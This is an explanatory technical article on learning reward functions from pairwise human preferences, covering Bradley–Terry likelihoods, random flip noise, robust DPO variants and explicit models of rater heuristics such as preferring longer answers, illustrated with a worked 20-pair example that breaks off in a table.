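# Learning rewards from biased pairwise preferences: modelling the rater's heuristic or assuming random errors

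## Pairwise preferences and the two ways a choice can mislead

Preference-based reward learning methods estimate what a person, called the rater, values from the choices they make between pairs of options. A computer program, called the learner, uses many such choices to search for a reward function, which gives every option a number that is higher for options the rater values more. The approach suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the robot to do a backflip. Developers of language models use the same approach, with raters comparing two answers to the same question.

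Some choices do not reflect what the rater values, so learning a reward from them requires a model of the rater's errors. The learned reward can depend heavily on that model, which may treat the errors as random or describe the heuristic that produced them.

### From choices to a reward

The learner works with features, which are numbers that describe an option. In an experiment by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and the features include its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person and how upright the cup stays. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

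r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

Here x is an option, f₁ to fₖ are its features, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights, the unknown reward parameters that the learner tries to estimate. If the options are written answers and the features are accuracy and length, a rater who cares only about accuracy has a weight of zero on length.

To get from choices to weights, the learner needs a likelihood: the probability of the observed choices for given reward parameters. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option 1 has reward r₁ and option 2 has reward r₂, the probability that the rater chooses option 1 is

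P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where exp is the exponential function. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing option 1 equal its reward advantage, r₁ − r₂. With no advantage the choice is a coin toss. An advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of being chosen, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

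Many versions add a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the rewards:

P(1 over 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

Setting β to 1 gives the plain formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that as β goes from zero to infinity, the rater goes from choosing completely at random to choosing perfectly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that when β is infinite, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must have at least as much reward as the other. A single wrong choice would then rule out the true reward, which is one reason to keep β finite.

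Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling all the weights, so the learner can separate the two only if something fixes the scale. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. (They write the parameter as a temperature, τ, which is 1/β.)

Bayes' rule completes the method. The learner starts from a prior, a set of probabilities over reward parameters before any choice comes in. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the choices and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

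P(w | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w)

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward parameters after seeing the choices. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that option 1's reward is 1 higher than option 2's or that it is 1 lower. With β = 1, the rater picks option 1 with probability 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. One choice of option 1 therefore raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%, because the model treats choices as independent given the rewards, so their probabilities multiply.

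When the likelihood is right, the learner's uncertainty estimates can be reliable even with little data. Shen and colleagues simulated raters who followed their model and prior exactly. With 10 or 25 comparisons, the learner's 90% intervals contained the true weights (scaled by the temperature) about 89% of the time. That result depends on the raters choosing as the model assumes. Merker and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model typically assumes raters respond to reward alone.

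### Slips and heuristics

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about rater error that leads exactly to the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. Each answer has a true reward, which is the same for every rater. A rater perceives that reward with some error and picks the answer that seems higher. The difference between the errors on the two answers is a fresh random draw each time from the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero.

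The most important assumption here is that the errors are centred on zero. This describes slips, where the rater's attention wanders, or two answers seem about equally good and the rater more or less guesses. No feature predicts which way a slip will go, so a slip is as likely to turn a choice for the longer answer into a choice for the shorter one as the reverse. Slips therefore average out. If 100 raters judge the same pair and each slips one time in five, about 80 of them choose the better option, and adding raters makes the majority clearer.

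People do make slips, or at least contradict themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the pairs, shuffling the patients' left and right positions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern among ten people who compared AI answers in sessions three days apart. Their "slightly better" judgments were less consistent than their "much better" ones. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern, since a small reward advantage leaves the odds near even. But some slips, such as clicking the wrong button, can also happen on easy pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) simulates such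 errors separately and describes the resulting choices as ones that no reward function can explain. Not every reversal is a slip, however. Keswani and colleagues found that, between sessions, some participants had simplified their way of deciding.

A heuristic is a shortcut rule. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), which fits models of such rules to kidney-allocation choices, borrows a definition from the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier: a strategy that ignores part of the information to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately. A heuristic can serve the rater well, but it causes trouble for a reward learner when it departs from the reward, because it then departs in the same direction each time. A rater who judges responses by length will also give the same answer whenever the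 same pair is repeated, so a consistency check catches slips but not the heuristic.

More data does not remove a consistent bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that the effects of stress on raters average out like noise as the dataset grows if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if they keep shifting judgments in the same direction, even when raters work independently. The paper offers a hypothesis and no data of its own, but this point follows from how averaging works and applies to any heuristic.

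People can often describe the rules they use. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get an available kidney. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, compared three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning aloud. Each patient's profile listed six features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and the years already spent on the waiting list.

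Ten of the 20 put thresholds on features or transformed them in other non-linear ways. Some treated dependents as a yes-or-no feature, so a patient with one child counted the same as a patient with two. If such a rater actually values each additional dependent, the threshold hides part of that value, and the resulting error always goes against the patient with more dependents. A learner trained on many such pairs will give extra dependents little weight.

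Other participants counted each patient's advantages. One gave a patient "3 pros", for dependents, years of life and normal weight, against two for the other patient, but also said that dependents and years of life weighed more. Counting without weights, which psychologists call tallying, scores one extra year of life the same as fifteen, so it works against any patient whose case rests on a single large advantage. Eight participants decided hard cases by one prominent feature. One of them felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

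The interviews show that a single rater's departures from a weighted sum can follow a describable pattern. They cannot show how common these rules are, because only twenty people explained three choices each, and people's stated reasons may differ from their actual ones.

### Twenty pairs of answers

In an invented example, a rater compares 20 pairs of written answers that differ in accuracy and length. The more accurate answer is longer in 12 pairs and shorter in the other 8. These 8 are conflict comparisons, pairs in which the heuristic "pick the longer answer" selects the option with the lower true reward.

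| Type of pair | Pairs | More accurate answer chosen | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate answer is longer | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| More accurate answer is shorter (conflict comparisons) | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The learner considers hypothesis A, that accuracy determines the reward, and hypothesis B, that length outweighs accuracy. Both predict the same choice in each of the first 12 pairs, so those pairs can't be used to tell which is right. In the conflict comparisons, 6 choices contradict A and 2 contradict B.

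In this example A is correct, even though B does better on a simple count. The rater values accuracy but sometimes goes by length instead of reading closely. Whether the learner can infer A depends on which explanations its likelihood allows for those six choices.

Length is a realistic example of a rater's heuristic. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, found that human raters slightly preferred the longer answer, and did so a little more than AI judges. This preference grew with the difference in length, up to about 100 words, and then shrank. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers raters preferred were systematically longer, even where the extra length did not improve safety-critical quality.

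### Whether the bias is a real preference

Calling A the truth assumes that the rater has a reward distinct from the choices they make. Sun and colleagues list this as the first assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption can be rejected. In the economic tradition of revealed preference, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, what people prefer is what they choose. On this view, a rater who takes the longer answer in six out of eight conflict comparisons likes long answers, so B is correct and there is no bias to remove.

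The objection has force even for people who think that choices can be mistaken. Longer answers often contain more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them outright. *JudgmentBench* (2026) observes that good legal work deals with edge cases and fine distinctions, which may take more words. In an even clearer case from the kidney interviews, one participant treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter and explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. That sounds like a considered moral view, but in the data it would look identical to a shortcut. A 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann suggests that choices alone may be unable to show which it is.

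The best short reply is to define a mistake by what the rater would do on reflection. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) counts a choice that breaks a rule as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding the rule and what the choice implies. In the experiment, participants first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, for example that someone who picks lottery p over q and q over r should pick p over r. About 85% wanted to follow the standard rules, compared with roughly 10% for deliberately perverse versions. Participants then chose between lotteries and often broke rules they had endorsed. When shown the conflicts between their rules and their choices, they revised their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

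A person's choices can therefore differ from their settled view, and the person can sometimes tell us so. But the result does not cover every kind of bias. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They found that people saw their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, and they suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the harder rules even when prompted.

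The test for the 20 pairs would be to show the rater the six disputed choices again, with the errors in the longer answers marked. The example supposes that the rater would then switch, which would show that they had been using length as a shortcut. If they kept choosing the longer answers, they might really value length or might still have missed the errors.

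## Treating wrong choices as random flips at an unknown rate

A learner can rarely ask the rater which choices were mistakes, so it needs a general rule for how mistakes arise. The simplest rule is flip noise. The rater makes a choice that reflects the reward, and then, with probability ε, the record shows the opposite choice. Under this rule, ε is the same for every pair and flips are independent, whatever their cause.

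### The flip likelihood

Let p be the probability of the recorded choice if there were no flips, taken for example from the Bradley–Terry model. The recorded choice can come about in two ways. Either the rater made it and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the rater made the opposite choice and a flip reversed it, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding these gives the flip likelihood:

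q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, a choice's probability falls from 95% to 86% if it was likely, and rises from 0% to 10% if it was impossible. If p is the probability without flips and q is the probability with them, then q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips shrink every probability's distance from ½ by the same factor.

Christiano and colleagues used a version of this formula for their robot videos. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of error, even when one option is far better, so they assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time and follows the Bradley–Terry probability p otherwise. A random answer matches the recorded choice half the time, so the probability of that choice is 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9p. This is the flip likelihood with ε = 0.05.

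Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a choice against a reward advantage of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one wrong click on an obvious pair could nearly rule out the true reward function. With a flip rate of ε = 0.05, the same choice has a probability of just over 5%, and no single choice can shift the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

The flip rate ε has to be below one half. At exactly one half, q is one half whatever p is, so the choices carry no information about the reward. If ε can exceed one half, two different explanations fit the same data, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves q unchanged. For example, a rater who values accuracy and has 10% of choices flipped produces the same data as one who values inaccuracy and has 90% flipped. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Reward misalignment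 as an opportunity for materials discovery* that the rate is identifiable (recoverable in principle from unlimited data) only below one half.

### Averaging over the flip rate

A learner that does not know the flip rate can marginalise it, which means averaging the likelihood over all values of ε, weighted by a prior. The calculation is simplest for a rater who always follows the reward apart from flips. Each candidate reward function then either agrees with a recorded choice, which has probability 1 − ε, or contradicts it, which has probability ε. If a reward function with parameters w contradicts k of the n choices, the likelihood for a known flip rate is

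P(choices | w, ε) = ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k)

A convenient prior for an unknown proportion is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is ε^(a−1)(1 − ε)^(b−1)/B(a, b). The beta function B(a, b) in the denominator makes the total probability equal one. Multiplying the likelihood by this density only adds to the exponents, so the average is another beta function:

P(choices | w) = ∫₀¹ ε^(k+a−1) (1 − ε)^(n−k+b−1) dε / B(a, b) = B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

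Setting a = b = 1 gives a flat prior, under which every flip rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The result is then

P(choices | w) = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n.

The reward parameters enter these formulas only through k, so two reward functions that contradict the same number of choices have the same likelihood, whichever choices they contradict. Six contradicted choices scattered over all kinds of pairs have the same effect on the likelihood as six that all favour the longer answer.

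### The 20 pairs of answers under flip noise

In the 20-pair example, the correct hypothesis A (accuracy determines the reward) contradicts 6 choices, and the wrong hypothesis B (length outweighs accuracy) contradicts 2.

Suppose the learner fixes ε at 0.05. The likelihood is 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴ under A and 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ under B, so the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.05)⁴ = 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1 in favour of B. If A and B started out equally likely, the learner is almost certain of the wrong reward after 20 choices.

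With a flat prior on ε, the likelihood is 1/(21 × 38,760) under A and 1/(21 × 190) under B, so the odds in favour of B fall to 204 to 1. Restricting ε to values below one half raises them slightly, to about 212 to 1, because values above one half add a little more to A's likelihood than to B's.

| Assumption about the flip rate | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 96 million to 1 |
| Fixed at 5% | 130,000 to 1 |
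| Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% | 3,900 to 1 |
| Flat prior from 0 to one half | 212 to 1 |
| Flat prior from 0 to 1 | 204 to 1 |
| Fixed at 30% | 30 to 1 |

Averaging helps because A fits the data best at a high flip rate. Six contradictions in 20 are very unlikely at a 5% flip rate but unremarkable at 30%, and the flat prior includes both rates. The prior still matters a good deal. A prior with an expected flip rate of about 5% that allows other rates gives odds of 3,900 to 1, while fixing the rate at 30% in advance would give only 30 to 1.

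None of these assumptions favours A. For any flip rate ε below one half, each extra contradiction multiplies the likelihood by ε/(1 − ε), which is less than one. B therefore has the higher likelihood at every such rate, and also when the likelihood is averaged over them. Under this model, the learner would end up preferring A only if it started with odds of more than 212 to 1 in A's favour, and more choices in the same proportions would raise the odds required.

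A learner that wrongly settles on B will also wrongly conclude that the rater is fairly reliable. With the flat prior from 0 to 1, the learner's average estimate of ε is 32% if A is true and 14% if B is true.

### Errors that depend on the reward gap

Flip noise makes errors as common on obvious pairs as on close ones, whereas the Bradley–Terry model concentrates them on close pairs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates Bradley–Terry raters at different temperatures (1/β). If a rater judges a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%.

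A flip rate of 18.75% has the same effect on that pair, but the two models predict different accuracies on easier pairs. Where the rater was right 99% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers this to 91%, while the flips lower it to 81%. As the reward gap grows, accuracy approaches 100% under the doubled temperature but never exceeds 81.25% with flips.

A learner can put a prior on β and average over β instead of ε. Simpson and Gurevych (2019) do the equivalent in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* by multiplying the whole reward function by an unknown scale and inferring the scale from the choices. In the 20-pair example this may change very little. If every pair has a reward advantage of 1, every pair has the same flip rate, 1/(1 + exp(β)), so β = 2.94 corresponds to ε = 0.05. B has the higher likelihood as long as β is positive, because the flip rate is then below one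 half.

When reward gaps differ in size, counting contradictions is not enough, because a contradiction on a close pair lowers a hypothesis's likelihood less than one on an easy pair. Suppose that the eight conflict comparisons have a reward gap of 0.5 under A and 4 under B, and that both hypotheses give the other 12 choices the same probability. With β = 1 and no flips, the data favour A by about 3.9 to 1, even though A contradicts more choices, because B gives very low probability to the two choices it contradicts. Adding a 5% flip rate raises those two probabilities enough that the data favour B by about 2.2 to 1. Allowing for random errors can therefore weaken the evidence against a wrong reward as well as the evidence against the right one.

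The closed form also disappears when p is logistic, because each choice then has its own p and the likelihood is a product of n different factors. But ε is a single number, so a computer can still average over it by evaluating the product at many closely spaced values. Okabe and colleagues do this for both ε and the scale that converts reward differences into log-odds. They fit a reward function to experts' comparisons of materials, freeze it, and then compute a posterior for ε, averaged over the scale, from comparisons left out of the fitting. Their flexible reward function fits its training choices almost perfectly, so using those choices would make the flip rate look too low. They estimated a flip rate of about 5%.

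The flip rate ε and β can be inferred together only if the pairs vary in difficulty. If all the reward gaps are the same size, every pair has the same error rate, which many combinations of ε and β could produce. Errors on very easy pairs distinguish ε from β, because a high β makes such errors nearly impossible unless choices are also flipped at random.

### A separate rate for each rater

Large datasets combine choices from many people, some of whom take more care than others. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a model called BBQ that gives each rater a quality score between 0 and 1. A rater with quality 0.9 follows the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, which is what Christiano and colleagues assumed of every rater. A rater of quality Q has a flip rate of (1 − Q)/2, which is at most one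 half.

The learner estimates the item scores and the raters' qualities together by repeating two steps. It first uses its current estimates to compute the probability that each choice was informed rather than a coin toss. For a rater of quality 0.9, this is 94% if the model gave the choice a probability of 95%, and 47% if the model gave it 5%. It then updates each rater's quality to roughly the average of these probabilities over that rater's choices, and re-estimates the item scores with each choice weighted by its probability of being informed. A prior keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when a rater has made few choices.

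Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on several datasets, including judgments of 28 image-compression models. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and checked how often each method picked the top model on an official leaderboard. With raters who had passed a screening for eyesight and display quality, BBQ picked it 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a Bradley–Terry model that treats all raters as equally reliable. With unscreened raters, BBQ picked it 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the Bradley–Terry model and 32% for Crowd-BT, an earlier method that gives each rater a reliability score. The three methods' agreement with the leaderboard's overall order was almost identical, so BBQ's improvement was mostly at the top of the ranking.

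BBQ handles carelessness well, but its quality score measures agreement with the other raters. If most raters in a group choose the longer answer and one reads every answer closely, the item scores will mostly reflect length. The careful rater will often contradict those scores and so receive a low quality score. Simpson and Gurevych make a related criticism of earlier methods such as Crowd-BT, which treat disagreement as error even though it may reflect different preferences. Their own model represents each person's reward as a shared consensus plus a personal deviation. This accounts for unusual tastes, but a shortcut that everyone uses would still become part of the consensus.

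A few of the unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. BBQ's flip rates stop at one half, so it can only ignore such raters, not learn from them by reversing their choices.

### Correcting for flips when training language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. It treats an answer's reward as proportional to the log of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing that answer and its probability before this training. Training minimises the loss L = −log p, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice, so every flipped choice pushes the model towards the worse answer.

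The direct remedy is to replace p with q and minimise −log q. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare this with two alternatives that combine L with L′, the loss for the reverse of the recorded choice:

- Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises (1 − ε)L + εL′.
- Robust DPO, their own method, minimises [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

The minus sign in robust DPO cancels the effect of the flips on average. A record is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. In the average over both cases, the loss for the wrong choice drops out, and the loss for the right choice has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals one. The average loss therefore equals the loss on clean data.

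If people would choose the first answer in a pair 90% of the time without flips, a 10% flip rate lowers this to 82% in the data. Plain DPO learns the 82%, which matches the formula that Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive for its optimum in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. Robust DPO recovers the 90%. Conservative DPO, given the right flip rate, learns 75.6%, because it applies that rate again to data that already contains flips, which makes the model more cautious but does not correct the error.

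*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising −log q leads to the same reward as clean data, given unlimited data and the correct flip rates. Chowdhury and colleagues object that −log q is also biased, since its average differs from the clean loss. They are right about the bias, but it does not change the reward learned under these conditions.

The bounds in *Provably Robust DPO* imply that, even with a perfect correction, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs on clean data, where ε is the flip rate. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

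Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons of which they had flipped 40% at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, where the true flip rate is unknown, they assumed a rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate of the language model Llama-2-7b by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The theory assumes that the flip rate ε is known. In practice, the team suggests choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

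### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

A single flip rate is unlikely to fit all pairs when some are long, technical or nearly tied. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, predicts a separate rate ε for each pair, using a logistic regression on features such as the average length of the two answers, the absolute difference in their lengths, and how predictable the text is. It alternates between training this regression and training the language model. If the predicted rate for a pair exceeds one half, the language model learns from the opposite of the recorded choice.

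Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on simulated flips that depended on such features. With 40% of the choices in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO still predicted 71% of clean test choices correctly, compared with 52% for plain DPO and 48% for robust DPO, which is slightly worse than guessing. Robust DPO had still worked with 40% random flips in the film-review experiment, but that experiment differed in both the task and the kind of error. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair for which their simulated flip rate exceeded 0.8 and left the others alone, so the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of pairs, where every choice was wrong. The test also favoured FA-DPO, since a logistic model of the pairs' features had generated the flips.

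*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) reports similar tests with simulated robots and RIME, a method designed to filter out uniform flips. RIME treats a choice as suspect if the reward learned so far makes it very unlikely. This works poorly if the errors fall on pairs where the learned reward makes both choices about equally likely, because neither choice is then suspect. With 30% of choices flipped, a simulated cheetah's average return was 473 under uniform flips and 182 when the flips fell on the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Some patterns were easier to handle than uniform flips. For example, a simulated walker did better when flips depended on the size of the forces in its joints, possibly because RIME could learn to recognise the affected pairs.

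*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own flip rate. Because that many separate rates could fit any data, the method adds a penalty that keeps most of them at exactly zero. The paper also shows how little one choice can reveal about whether it was flipped. Even a learner given the true rewards and a 50% prior probability of a flip would judge this wrongly 27% of the time for a reward advantage of 1, and 5% of the time for an advantage of 3.

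The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit and looks for choices that contradict it. Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it recovers the right reward if the initial fit points in the right direction. In the 20-pair example, the initial fit would favour B, because B contradicts fewer choices. The method would then flag as possible errors the two choices in which the rater picked the shorter, more accurate answer.

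### Where noise becomes a heuristic

A flip rate can vary widely between pairs and still describe noise, as long as it stays below one half on every pair. The option with the higher reward is then always the more likely choice, and asking enough raters about the same pair will reveal it. If the rate exceeds one half on some recognisable kind of pair, the majority choice there is wrong. In the 20-pair example, if A is true, the error rate is zero on the 12 ordinary pairs and 75% on the 8 conflict pairs.

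Making the flip rate depend on features does not necessarily capture which answer the mistakes favour. FA-DPO's features ignore the order of the two answers, and Li and colleagues assume that swapping the options leaves the flip rate unchanged. Such a model can learn that raters make more mistakes when the answers differ greatly in length, but it cannot represent that the mistakes favour the longer answer.

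To express that, the rate has to depend on the direction of the error. Qu and colleagues describe a model with two rates. In the case of length, let η be the probability that the rater would choose the longer answer without errors. Let ε₀ be the chance that such a choice is flipped to the shorter answer, and ε₁ the chance of a flip from shorter to longer. The probability that the record shows the longer answer is

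q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)(η − ½) + (ε₁ − ε₀)/2

If the two rates are equal, the last term is zero and the errors are ordinary flip noise. If they differ, the last term pushes every choice towards the same kind of answer, regardless of the reward.

Suppose that, without errors, raters would choose the shorter of two answers 70% of the time. If 28% of choices flip at random in both directions, the shorter answer still gets 59% of the recorded choices. If instead 40% of the choices for the shorter answer flip and none flip the other way, the total share of flipped choices is still 28%, but the longer answer gets 58% of the recorded choices. A learner given only the overall error rate cannot distinguish these cases.

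The one-way case, with ε₀ = 0, describes a rater who follows the heuristic "pick the longer answer" with probability ε₁ and chooses by the reward the rest of the time.

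## Writing the rater's heuristic into the likelihood

If we know which shortcut a rater tends to take, we can build it into the likelihood. We can then jointly estimate the reward and how often the rater takes the shortcut.

### The recipe

The first step is to write a forward model, a formula that turns reward parameters w and heuristic parameters φ into the probability of each choice. φ may be a single number, such as the heuristic rate h, which is the probability that the heuristic and not the reward makes a given choice. The learner then puts priors on w and φ, and Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over both:

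P(w, φ | choices) ∝ P(choices | w, φ) × P(w) × P(φ)

Finally, the learner marginalises φ, because it only wants to know the reward:

P(w | choices) = ∫ P(w, φ | choices) dφ

Averaging over φ includes uncertainty about the heuristic in the reward estimate. Fixing φ at its best-fitting value would make that estimate overconfident. The same method handles flip noise with an unknown rate, with φ = ε.

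The approach goes back to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats every departure from the reward as random noise will infer that this person values smoking.

The data were walks through a small grid of streets to one of several restaurants. The forward model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d measured in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, at $3.44 against $3.23. Someone who discounts like this may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop and give in. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner infers the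 value of each restaurant together with k, the noise level, the walker's beliefs about which places are open, and whether the walker foresees temptation.

In one test, the walker ate at a donut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, since the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the detour only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to both the model's answer and an even split. Because the walks were invented, agreement with human judges shows that the inference is natural but doesn't show that it recovers anyone's real preferences.

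### Computing the posterior

Evans and colleagues computed their posterior on a grid. The learner applies Bayes' rule to every combination of evenly spaced values of the unknowns. To marginalise φ, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations that share the same w. This is simple and reliable for a few unknowns, but with ten values for each, two unknowns need 100 combinations and ten unknowns need ten billion.

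Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the grid with a random walk through the possible values. In its simplest form, the learner starts from some combination of w and φ and proposes a small random change. If the new combination has a higher posterior probability, the learner moves there. If it has a third of the current combination's probability, the learner moves there one time in three and otherwise stays put. After many steps, the share of time spent near any combination approximates its posterior probability. Only ratios of probabilities matter, so the learner never has to rescale them to add up to one. The learner can marginalise over φ by ignoring its recorded values.

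Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use this method to infer what language models value from their choices in economic games. They estimate four preference parameters together with five behavioural ones, including a tendency to repeat the last action and a probability of looking only one step ahead. For example, a player might contribute little to a shared fund because it cares little about the other player or because it fails to look ahead, and the joint posterior allows for both explanations. Estimating both sets of parameters predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning. The subjects were language models, so this supports the method but provides little evidence about human raters.

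### A switch between the reward and the heuristic

A heuristic can enter the forward model in several ways. The simplest is a switch, in which the heuristic decides with probability h and the reward decides otherwise:

P(1 over 2) = (1 − h) × σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) + h × s

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, so the first term is the Bradley–Terry model. The number s is 1 if the heuristic favours option 1, 0 if it favours option 2, and ½ if it favours neither.

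*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) introduces FactorBT, a model of this kind for paid online workers. FactorBT gives each worker a separate heuristic rate. It replaces the fixed s with a logistic function of features that should not matter, such as which option is on the left of the screen, and estimates how strongly each worker reacts to them. It uses the best-fitting parameter values rather than averaging over possible values.

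One test used 13,856 judgments from 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. The team added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until they equalled the real workers in number. Of the methods compared, only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. Crowd-BT scores only reliability, so it treats someone who always picks the left option as answering at random and learns nothing from them. FactorBT can still learn from a worker who is only sometimes biased.

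The results were less clear for comparisons of search-result pages, where some workers favoured Yandex because they recognised its design. Bugakova and colleagues added simulated workers, half of whom always chose the left page and half the Yandex page. Crowd-BT then looked more stable than FactorBT, even though it models no biases. The researchers do not explain this result. FactorBT also recovered the workers' sensitivities less well than the quality of the options. In a simulation, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for quality but only about 0.5 for the sensitivities.

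### The 20 pairs of answers with the heuristic included

In the 20-pair example, A (accuracy determines the reward) is correct and B (length outweighs accuracy) is wrong. Suppose the rater uses the heuristic with probability h, picking the longer answer, and otherwise always picks the answer with the higher reward. Suppose also that each choice then flips with probability ε = 0.05.

If A is true, reward and heuristic disagree in the 8 conflict comparisons. The record shows the longer answer with probability

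0.95h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.9h

In the other 12 pairs, reward and heuristic agree, so the longer answer has a probability of 0.95 whatever h is. If B is true, they agree in all 20 pairs. The likelihoods are therefore

P(choices | A, h) = 0.95¹² × (0.05 + 0.9h)⁶ × (0.95 − 0.9h)²

P(choices | B, h) = 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.00099

A coarse grid shows how the likelihood of A depends on h:

| Heuristic rate h | Chance of the longer answer in a conflict comparison, if A is true | Likelihood of A |
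|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0000000076 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.00012 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0021 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.0059 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.00099 |

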